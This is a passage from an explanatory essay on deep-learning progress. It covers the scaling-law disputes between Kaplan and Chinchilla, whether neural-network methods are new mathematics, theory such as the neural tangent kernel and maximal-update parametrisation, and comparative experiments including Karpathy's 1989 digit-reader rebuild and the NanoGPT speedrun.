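Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap to how weights were counted. Kaplan's team left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, which holds half the weights in a model with about 20 million. When Pearce and Song applied Hoffmann's formula to Kaplan's range of model sizes and counted weights as Kaplan did, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations overlap but differ in how much of the gap they attribute to counting alone. In the table above, counting accounts for a little over a third of it.

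The Chinchilla paper also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed its data from the colours of the points in a published graph and found that the fit from its third method was wrong. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 made the published formula worse. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected one implies about 20, in line with the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published weight counts differed from a standard calculation by up to 15%, but that this barely affected the ratio of tokens to weights.

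Those checks all assume that the formula has the right shape. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, dispute that. In their data, increasing N and D together helps more than the sum of two separate penalties allows. They raise the sum to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On their largest test runs, this cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%. At the compute levels of frontier models, the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to weights can differ by a factor of 100. The 20-token rule is therefore well supported near the scales where people have tested it, but risky to rely on far beyond them.

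### Training past the rule

Both rules minimise the loss for a given training budget and ignore the cost of using the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, minimise the total instead:

6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

Suppose a developer wants to reach the loss in the last row of the allocation table with a model of 35 billion weights instead of 69 billion. According to the corrected formula, this takes 3.5 trillion training tokens and 29% more training compute. The smaller model then needs about half as much arithmetic for each token it processes in use, so its total compute, including training, is lower after about 2.4 trillion tokens. To choose between the two sizes, the developer has to guess before training how much the model will be used.

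Developers now use much more data per weight than this. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 per weight for the version with 70 billion weights and almost 1,900 for the one with 8 billion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion. The ratio is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because only some of their weights are active for each token. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is 22 per weight, or 400 per active weight.

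Sardana and colleagues tested whether small models keep improving when heavily overtrained. They trained a model with 150 million weights on up to 10,000 tokens per weight, and its loss was still falling at the end, but more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter runs predicted. Those formulas therefore underestimate the compute that heavy overtraining needs to reach a given loss. Overtraining has a compute-equivalent gain below 1, even when it saves money overall.

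### What kind of advance each one is

Attention is grade (b), a new arrangement of old operations. Matrix multiplication and softmax had long been familiar, and statisticians had been predicting values by similarity-weighted averages since Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed the method in 1964. Building a whole language network this way was new. Mixture-of-experts is also grade (b).

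The scaling laws are harder to place, because they are measurements. The mathematics used to find them (curve fitting and minimisation under a constraint) is grade (a). The laws would reach grade (c) if somebody derived them from a precise description of text and training. Hoffmann and colleagues offer part of such a derivation. Theory for two-layer networks suggests that the size penalty shrinks as 1/N^½, and the best guaranteed rate for stochastic gradient descent suggests 1/D^½ for the data penalty. Equal exponents correctly imply that model size and data should grow together. But the measured exponents are only about 0.35, so doubling the model cuts its penalty by 21%, not the theoretical 29%. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which people used long before statistical mechanics explained it, and hoped for a similar theory of language models.

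## Whether the changes are new mathematics

Developers use the scaling laws although nobody has derived them from first principles, and much of the field works this way. In 2017 the Toronto researcher David Duvenaud told MIT Technology Review that deep learning resembled engineering before physics. In his analogy, somebody builds a bridge that stays up, somebody else's bridge falls down until they add pillars, and then everyone wants pillars. A method developed by this kind of trial and error can work very well without containing any new mathematics.

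Several people have concluded that the methods contain little new mathematics. *Deep Feedforward Networks* calls the modern network "the culmination of centuries of progress" in approximating functions, and dates the chain rule to 1676 and gradient descent to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1847. It singles out two algorithmic changes since the 1980s, cross-entropy and rectified linear units. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the 1989 digit reader in 2022 and thought that not much had changed on the large scale. In *Deep Learning*, an introduction for applied mathematicians, Higham and Higham (2018) found the familiar concepts of calculus, approximation theory, optimisation and linear algebra at the heart of the subject. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, a short essay on the revival of neural networks, described theoretical progress since the 1980s as "mostly incremental" and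 credited the revival to faster processors.

Another Edge essay, *Differentiable Programming*, disagrees about the role of processors. It argues that the original networks fall far short of newer ones even with modern hardware and data, and attributes the difference to weight sharing. But the 1989 digit reader already shared weights, so that idea also dates from the 1980s.

The best case that the changes are new mathematics comes from mathematicians who look at how networks have affected their own subject. Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI raises new problems and "drives the development of new mathematics". One researcher interviewed for Plus Magazine's *opening black box* spoke of "genuinely new phenomena the practitioners have unearthed". A little-known paper, *Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025), goes further and claims that neural networks themselves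 advance mathematics, "driven largely by non-mathematicians", partly because they easily handle functions composed of many layers, which mathematicians treat with caution. This reason is weak, since using such functions successfully doesn't prove anything about them.

Peyré and Goodfellow can both be right, because Goodfellow was writing about the methods and Peyré about the theory that grew up around them.

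Neither Goodfellow nor Karpathy appears to have publicly changed his mind in 2025 or 2026, and even researchers who are optimistic about theory largely agree with them about methods. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a mathematical theory is emerging, and two of them, Arthur Jacot and Jeremy Cohen, led some of the best-known work on it. Yet they say that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They compare deep learning to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped motivate it.

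Opinions of the theory itself have shifted more. Gitta Kutyniok's *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which has the same title as Peyré's later article, called the foundations preliminary "at best". The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) says that mathematicians at first agreed they did not understand why the technology worked so well, but that the field has since matured.

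### Grading the changes

The table grades the novelty of the main changes as (a) known mathematics, (b) a new algorithm, (c) a new theorem or (d) a concept that other fields take up.

| Change | Entered practice | Mathematics it uses | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in networks | 1986 | Chain rule (1676), reverse differentiation (1970) | (a) |
| Convolutional layers with learned weights | 1989 | Convolution (18th century) | (b) |
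| Cross-entropy with softmax | Late 1980s | Boltzmann distribution (1868), maximum likelihood (1912–22) | (a) |
| LSTM | 1997 | Logistic function (1838) | (b) |
| Rectified linear units | About 2009 | Maximum of two numbers, used in networks since 1975 | (a) |
| Rules for starting weights | 2010–15 | Variance of a sum of independent terms (1853) | (a) |
| Adam | 2014 | Stochastic approximation (1951), momentum (1964) | (b) |
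| Adversarial training | 2014 | Minimax games (1928) | (b) |
| Batch normalisation | 2015 | Standardising by mean and standard deviation (1890s) | (a) |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Stepwise corrections, as in Euler's method (1768) | (b) |
| Attention and the transformer | 2014–17 | Similarity-weighted averages (1964) | (b) |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | 2017 | Mixture models (1894) | (b) |
| PPO and GRPO | 2017–24 | Importance sampling (1940s–50s), likelihood-ratio gradients (1960s) | (b) |
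| Diffusion loss | 2020 | Least squares (1805), score matching (2005) | (b) |
| Scaling laws | 2020–22 | Curve fitting, constrained minimisation (18th century) | (a) |
| Maximal-update parametrisation | 2022 | Central limit theorem (1810), plus a new theorem (2021) | (c) |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2023 | Bradley-Terry model (1952) | (b) |
| Muon | 2024 | Polar decomposition (1902), Schulz's iteration (1933) | (b) |
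| Constrained hyper-connections | 2025 | Sinkhorn and Knopp's rescaling (1967) | (a) |

Of the 19 changes, seven are grade (a), eleven are grade (b) and one is grade (c). In most rows, even the youngest mathematical ingredient was at least about 50 years old when the method entered practice. This is partly because the table leaves out some newer ingredients, such as AdaGrad, which was three years old when Adam borrowed from it.

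Someone else might move several rows between (a) and (b), but it is harder to see how any could move up to (c). A few of the methods came with proofs but did not depend on them. The theorem about adversarial training assumes ideal players, Adam's original convergence proof was wrong, and Ma and colleagues proved their results about a simplified version of Muon more than a year after people had begun to use Muon itself.

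Rectification is very simple mathematics, since it only takes the larger of two numbers. But *Deep Feedforward Networks* cites a 2009 study by Kevin Jarrett and colleagues in which rectification improved image recognition more than any other factor they tested. On small datasets, it was even more important than training the hidden layers, which could keep their random starting weights.

### What a network can represent

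The best-known theorem about neural networks, the universal approximation theorem, dates from 1989. George Cybenko considered networks with one hidden layer of n units,

u₁σ(v₁·x + b₁) + … + uₙσ(vₙ·x + bₙ)

where σ is a sigmoid. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance such as 0.01, some network of this form stays within that tolerance everywhere in the region. Later work extended the theorem to every continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial.

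Peyré outlines an elegant proof by Kurt Hornik. Hornik first replaces the sigmoid with a cosine. A product of two cosines is a sum of cosines, so multiplying two such networks gives another network of the same kind. Marshall Stone's generalisation of a theorem by Weierstrass then implies that these networks can approximate any continuous function. Finally, Hornik builds each cosine out of sigmoids.

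The theorem doesn't give the number of units the network needs, a way to find the weights, or any guarantee that the network will do well on new examples. The number of units could be enormous. If a function of one input between 0 and 1 has a slope that never exceeds 1, you can approximate it to within 0.01 by dividing the input range into 50 equal pieces and using a constant on each. The same grid for ten inputs has 50¹⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁷.

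Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that networks can avoid this explosion for some functions. His bound on the typical (root-mean-square) error is proportional to

R × B(f)/√n, where B(f) = ∫ |f̂(ω)| |ω| dω

R is the radius of the region, and f̂ is the Fourier transform of f, which breaks f into waves. B(f) is therefore large if f contains many rapid waves. Halving the bound takes four times as many units, regardless of the number of inputs. By contrast, halving the width of the cells in a grid with ten inputs multiplies their number by 1,024.

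The proof treats f as an average over infinitely many possible units and draws n of them at random. The error shrinks as 1/√n, as it does in an opinion poll. Barron's bound requires B(f) to be finite, and for some functions B(f) grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The bound also guarantees only that a good network exists, not that gradient descent will find it.

Both theorems came after backpropagation had spread, and neither changed how people train networks. If anything, practice moved towards many layers, although both theorems need only one hidden layer. The theorems did help explain why networks might succeed where older methods fail. E's *A mathematical perspective of machine learning* describes the accurate approximation of functions with very many inputs as central to modern machine learning.

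### What happens during training

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams could not prove in 1986 that gradient descent would usually avoid bad local minima. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach gave a partial answer in 2018, for networks with one hidden layer. Like Barron, they described the network by the distribution of its units. With infinitely many units and very small steps, this distribution follows a gradient flow, with distances between distributions defined by optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible. Under suitable starting conditions, if the flow converges, it reaches the lowest possible loss.

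This is good evidence for Peyré's view, since the theorem is also a result about a class of partial differential equations. Peyré describes a related equation for transformers, in which the tokens behave like interacting particles. In some simplified cases, the tokens all gather at a single point as the number of layers grows. But mathematicians developed the theory of gradient flows of this kind in the 1990s, and so far networks have mostly been a source of new problems for that theory.

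**The neural tangent kernel**, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. It is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. In the worked example of backpropagation, with two weights, these derivatives were 0.786 and 0.731 for the input x = 2, so K(2, 2) = 0.786² + 0.731² = 1.153. The output was 0.462 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the kernel predicts that one step will lower it by 0.1 × 1.153 × 0.462 = 0.053, which matches the actual change to three decimal places. For x′ = 1, K(2, 1) is 0.825, so the same step should lower that output by 0.038, as it does.

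The kernel normally changes as the weights change, but Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width if the starting weights are scaled in the usual way. Training with squared error and small steps then reduces to kernel regression, a well-understood statistical method, so theorists can predict the result exactly.

This limit leaves out much of what makes networks useful, because each weight moves so little that the hidden layers keep their random features instead of learning better ones. Simon and colleagues conclude that it is probably the wrong limit to study, and note that it often overestimates how much data a real network needs. The theory came long after the practice it describes and did not change how people pretrain networks. It has helped estimate which training examples influenced a given output, and it may describe fine-tuning better than pretraining,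 because fine-tuning often changes a model's weights only a little.

In **double descent**, a model's error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as the model gets more weights. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this can happen, with the error peaking where the model has just enough weights to fit the training data perfectly. Textbooks had taught only the first fall and the rise, which they explained by large models starting to fit noise.

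Linear regression shows the same behaviour, and a simple case has an exact formula. Suppose there are n = 100 training examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and the targets are pure noise with variance 1. Let p be the number of weights. Below the peak, the average extra squared error on new data is p/(n − p − 1). Above the peak, it is n/(p − n − 1) if the computer picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

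| Weights | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra squared error | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With 98 weights, a fit to 100 examples is extremely sensitive to noise. With 1,000 weights, there are many exact fits, and the smallest one spreads the noise thinly. (There is nothing to learn in this example, so no model at all would be best.)

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses simple models like this to argue that double descent is neither special to networks nor mysterious. He also points to theory that is decades old. Suppose that somebody can compress a trained model to C bits using a method chosen before training. Then, with 99% probability, its error rate on new data is at most

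training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 100)/(2n))

for n independent training examples. The number of weights doesn't appear. With a million examples and a model that compresses to 10 kilobytes, the second term is 0.17. At one megabyte it is 1.7, and the bound says nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. A large model can therefore have a useful guarantee, but only if it compresses well for the amount of data.

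Wilson's argument is about generalisation, and he accepts that networks are distinctive in other ways, such as learning their own representations of the data. Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, possibly because early stopping and similar practices remove the peak in test error. The paper argues that double descent is valuable because it makes theorists rethink old assumptions, for example about memorisation.

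**The edge of stability** is a more surprising discovery. For a loss of ½λw², where λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If η = 0.1 and λ = 19, the factor is −0.9 and |w| shrinks. If λ = 21, the factor is −1.1 and |w| grows without limit. The boundary is λ = 2/η, and under classical theory η should be small enough to keep λ below it.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when they trained real networks with exact gradients, the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, didn't stay below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It rose to about that value and hovered there, while the loss kept falling over the long run. Alex Damian and colleagues later explained why training doesn't diverge. Once the weights start to oscillate, the third derivatives of the loss push them towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness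 back down.

This explanation closely predicts the course of training in experiments, though mostly in those that use exact gradients, whereas developers estimate gradients from small random batches of data. Simon and colleagues add that nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The work has clarified what a learning rate does, but people still choose learning rates by experiment, as they did before.

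### A theory that changed practice

The maximal-update parametrisation is the clearest case of theory coming first. It arose from the main defect of the neural tangent kernel, which is that its features stay fixed during training. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu asked how the starting weights and learning rates should change as a network gets wider. They proved that every scaling that changes the network without making it diverge leads to either a limit with fixed features or one where the features keep changing. The maximal-update parametrisation gives the second kind of limit, and makes every layer's features change as much as possible without diverging.

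Its rule for Adam follows from a short argument. A hidden unit sums d weighted inputs, where d is the width. Adam changes each weight by about η, the learning rate. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the unit's total changes by about ηd. To keep that change the same size at every width, η must be proportional to 1/d. If the best learning rate is 0.004 at a width of 256, it should be 0.00025 at 4,096. The last layer also needs smaller starting weights, with a typical size of 1/d instead of the usual 1/√d.

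A developer can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. Cerebras used the method for some of its Cerebras-GPT models in 2023, and a Chinese team used it in 2024 for MiniCPM, a small language model.

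Qiu and colleagues derived the corresponding rules for newer optimisers. For Muon, the learning rate should be proportional to √(outputs/inputs), so it stays the same when a layer's inputs and outputs grow by the same factor. They note that several large Muon experiments had relied on incorrect rules of thumb.

The theorem assumes that the width goes to infinity while the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed, but real training runs last longer as models grow. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate could still drift at realistic widths, particularly for Shampoo-like optimisers, although splitting the matrices into blocks or controlling the spectral norm of each step reduced the drift. Simon and colleagues agree that the theory doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. How to extend the theory to depth is also unsettled. Dividing each residual block's output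 by the number of layers and dividing it by the square root of that number are both reasonable, but they lead to different networks.

Yang's framework has also produced mathematics outside neural networks, including new proofs of two classical laws about the eigenvalues of random matrices. This is a step towards grade (d), but the laws were already known, and it is not clear that mathematicians in other areas have adopted the framework.

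Theory has also helped explain how the learning rate should change with batch size. Practitioners knew that when they doubled the batch size in stochastic gradient descent, they should also double the learning rate. Theorists justified this by treating the noisy steps as a stochastic differential equation. In 2022 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to Adam. They found that Adam's learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large calls for twice the learning rate.

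### Only the chain rule?

*Differentiable Programming* describes backpropagation as "really just the chain rule", though it also praises how elegantly the algorithm applies the rule. If relying on known mathematics meant that an algorithm was not new, nearly every famous algorithm would be ruled out. The fast Fourier transform of 1965 only rearranges additions and multiplications, and Gauss had found the same method by about 1805. RSA encryption, from 1977, relies on a theorem that Euler published in 1763. Google's PageRank finds an eigenvector of a kind that Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius had studied by 1912.

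The reply can also be too broad, because if any new combination of old parts is new mathematics, then so is every new activation function. A fairer test might be whether something important can be proved about the method. The fast Fourier transform gives the exact answer in about n log n operations, and RSA decryption provably recovers the message. Backpropagation passes this test because of the 1984 theorem on how much computation a gradient needs. SwiGLU and batch normalisation have no comparable guarantee, and people use them because they did well in experiments. The complaint is therefore unfair to backpropagation, but it is more reasonable for many of the later changes.

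### Algorithms found by AI

AI systems have started to find new mathematics, and some of it concerns the operations that neural networks use most. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for such matrices was 49, achieved by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

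Nobody seems to have used this result to train networks. It saves 2% of the multiplications but requires extra additions, and it uses complex numbers, which are awkward for networks because their weights are real. Even Strassen's method, which saves an eighth of the multiplications each time it is applied, is rarely worthwhile on processors built to do ordinary matrix multiplication fast.

AlphaEvolve sped up training in a separate project that involved no new theorem. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made one important program 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The number of arithmetic operations stayed the same, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1.

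Older automated searches have produced formulas that people use. In 2017, Google researchers searched for activation functions and picked out x × σ(x), which they called Swish, although others had already proposed it. SwiGLU is built on Swish. Another Google search produced the optimiser Lion in 2023. Swish and Lion would both be grade (a) or (b) if a person had found them.

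## Experiments that compare old and new training methods

To learn how much a new method helps, researchers must train one network the old way and another the new way, whether a person or a program found the method. The smallest such comparison needs only a laptop and the 1989 digit-reading network.

### The 1989 digit reader with modern parts

The original zip code images seem to be lost, so Andrej Karpathy used digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, for his 2022 reconstruction. He shrank them to the original size and used the same number of training and test images as in 1989. He had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out, such as the exact connections between the two convolutional layers. He also used plain stochastic gradient descent, without scaling the steps by second derivatives. Training took 90 seconds instead of three days. The network misread 4.09% of the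 test digits, close to the 5.0% in 1989.

Karpathy then swapped in modern parts, keeping each change when he made the next.

| Change | Passes | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reconstruction of 1989) | 23 | 0.62% | 4.09% |
| Softmax and cross-entropy instead of tanh outputs and squared error | 23 | 0.00% | 4.38% |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 23 | 0.00% | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 1.70% | 2.19% |
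| Dropout, and rectified units instead of tanh | 80 | 1.47% | 1.59% |

Cross-entropy sped up learning, as it usually does, and the network now fitted every training image. But it had already fitted more than 99% of them, so there was little left to gain, and the test error did not improve. Four fifths of the total reduction came from the changes in the last two rows, which are mainly ways of preventing overfitting. (Rectified units made no substantial difference when Karpathy tried them alone in the original network.) The AdamW row also includes more than a change of optimiser, because AdamW's default settings add some weight decay.

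The small differences in the table may be due to chance. An error rate of 4.09% means 82 misclassified digits, and chance could easily change that count by about nine. Cross-entropy appeared to add only about six errors, while the image shifts removed 28.

The modern version also trained for longer, making 80 passes through the data instead of 23. This takes about 3.5 times the arithmetic, but Karpathy found that extra passes did little to improve the original network. As with weight sharing, the compute-equivalent gain may be undefined, because the old method might never have reached 1.59% error with only 7,291 images.

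He also trained a network with the old methods on 50,000 images, and its error was 2.74%. That run made 100 passes through the data and used about 30 times as much arithmetic as the reconstruction. It used almost nine times as much as the modern version, which had a lower error with a seventh of the images. Combining the modern methods with the larger dataset gave an error of 1.25%. The extra data cut the error by a third under the old methods but only by a fifth under the new ones, perhaps because shifted images and dropout already provide some of the same benefit. On a test this small, the difference between those two fractions is about four digits, too few to be sure that extra data helps the new methods less.

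A small vision transformer with a similar number of weights could not match the convolutional network. Residual connections and batch normalisation mostly help much larger networks, so Karpathy did not expect much from them here, and an experiment on this scale can't measure their value.

### Reverting parts of a transformer

Gundlach and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one component or revert it to an older form. They trained each version at several learning rates and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions achieved.

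| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each block | Normalising after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions | Sinusoidal positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| RMS normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

The 2017 transformer used sinusoidal position encodings. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text.

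Multiplying separate gains like these overstates progress. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, normalisation, method of encoding position and learning-rate schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. It was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7.

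They suggest that an old part may work worse in a modern network than it did in its original design. If so, reverting one part at a time makes each change look more important than it was.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, but they aren't independent evidence, because the 21.7 includes the same four changes as the 3.55. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs. When Gundlach and colleagues use individual training runs instead, they get 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

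### A gap that widens with compute

None of these gains comes near a factor of 22,000, the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million weights to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. To isolate the effect of architecture, they trained the LSTMs on modern web text with a cosine learning-rate schedule and without the dropout that older recipes recommended. In a test on one small LSTM, removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

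At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. They fitted the best results for each design with

L = 1.9 + A/C^α

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. These differences look small, but halving the part of the loss above 1.9 takes about 1,700 times as much compute with α = 0.093 and about 31,000 times as much with α = 0.067. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 seem to give about the same gain at every size tested. The advantage over the LSTM keeps growing.

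Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. In the paper's 2026 revision, the total gain over an LSTM at that scale is about 3,360-fold, which breaks down as follows.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
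| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

Logarithms are the natural scale here because the gains multiply. The result is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenisers or many smaller inventions could explain the gap, as could an error in the exponents.

An error in the exponents is a serious possibility. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend to about 65,000 times that compute. If Gundlach and colleagues make the gap between the exponents 25% narrower or wider while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. The upper figure exceeds the 22,000 to be explained. But the two largest changes still account for most of the gain in every version of the calculation.

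The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have published comparable work on LSTMs. The LSTMs here had one layer, and the backward pass through each text stopped after 32 tokens. Two-layer versions did worse, but a more thorough search might find an LSTM that scales better. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformer's attention little chance to use distant words.

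Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 for Chinchilla's rule from the published Chinchilla formula, whose constants Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4. This changes how the total is split between the first two rows of the table, but not the total itself, because the first row's figure depends on the second's.

### How the reference model sets the rate

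When a method's gain grows with compute, it is hard to say how fast methods are improving. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and only multiplies its compute by 4.1 each time, the historical trend for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, would stay at about 2. The table starts from an invented gain of 100 over the LSTM.

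| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 17 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 69 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. In year 3, an LSTM would need 433 times as much compute to match the company's model. But nobody has improved the method since year 0, so a researcher who compares each model with the previous year's design would report no progress. The claim that "algorithms improve by 63% a year" is therefore incomplete without a reference model and a compute budget.

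If training budgets stopped growing, the transformer's measured gain over the LSTM would stop growing too. Developers with little compute have also gained much less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP of perhaps 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in hardware. A valuable new method may also look unimpressive at the scale where people first test it, as residual connections did at 18 layers.

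### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun lets anyone try to beat the current best time, whereas in the experiments above one person or team chose what to compare. Contestants train a language model to a cross-entropy of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. The starting point, Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, had 124 million weights and took 45 minutes to train. Muon was developed during the contest. Contestants publish their code, so there is an unusually complete record of what worked.

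| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| Early autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7. One of these, switching to a newly released attention library, brought a 30% speedup. Ideas that contestants substantially adapted contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed 1.6. METR also rated how hard each idea was to see. The shallow and moderate ideas contributed a factor of 21, and the deep ones contributed about 1.5. One METR researcher made these judgements with the help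 of an AI model, so some of them could have been different.

Once the contest had caught up with published research, a larger share of its records came from new inventions. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and many of the improvements that then cut it by a fifth had not appeared anywhere else.

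Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists more than 70 improvements from January 2025 until training time reached 67.6 seconds. About three quarters of them each cut the time by less than 2%. They include better learning-rate settings, faster code for a single operation, lower-precision arithmetic and upgrades of the PyTorch library. Together they made training about three times as fast.

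Two much larger steps followed, and both relied partly on lookup tables. An earlier record had come from adding a table indexed by pairs of neighbouring tokens, which saved 5%. The 39.9-second record used an 84.6-million-row table for short phrases, along with 8-bit arithmetic, fewer layers and several other changes. The contest limits the number of weights active for each token, and a model can look up one row of a huge table without activating the rest.

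Brunborg's own record went further by using the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text showing which tokens followed each short sequence. For each prediction, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. After "If you prick us, do we not", the table can supply "bleed". The test text contains that passage from *The Merchant of Venice* and others that occur one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. Brunborg's model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19 on these passages, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for models without hints. Most of the total gain, though, comes from everyday phrases.

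This is a real improvement at the contest's task, but it is hard to compare with the earlier ones. The model now depends on a store of text far larger than its 124 million weights could hold, and the table covers passages that the network probably never trained on. Counting which words follow which is also an older way to predict text than neural language models. It is unclear how much hints would help a large model, since it would already have learned many of the common phrases.

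Hans Gundlach, who led the LSTM experiments, analysed the contest separately in 2026, when the total speedup was about 30-fold. He concluded that methods had improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year. He spread the gain over seven years because the starting recipe was close to that of 2019, and many early records came only from adding what researchers had discovered since then. Measured over the contest's own duration of less than two years, the rate would be more than sixfold a year. METR reports that another analyst, Parker Whitfill, arrived at a yearly rate similar to Gundlach's.

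Gundlach also estimated that nearly all the saving in time came from doing less arithmetic. Faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1, partly because Karpathy's code was already well optimised. It isn't clear whether this still holds for the latest records. If it does, the same seven-year calculation gives an average improvement of about 1.8 times a year for the 39.9-second record and 2.4 times a year for the 6.7-second one. The difference is due to a single idea from one contestant.

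Karpathy's January 2026 figure is higher than Gundlach's because it includes more sources of improvement. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Karpathy explained that training a model to the level of the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could now do it for about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 60, about 1.8 a year, includes better data and software as well as better methods.

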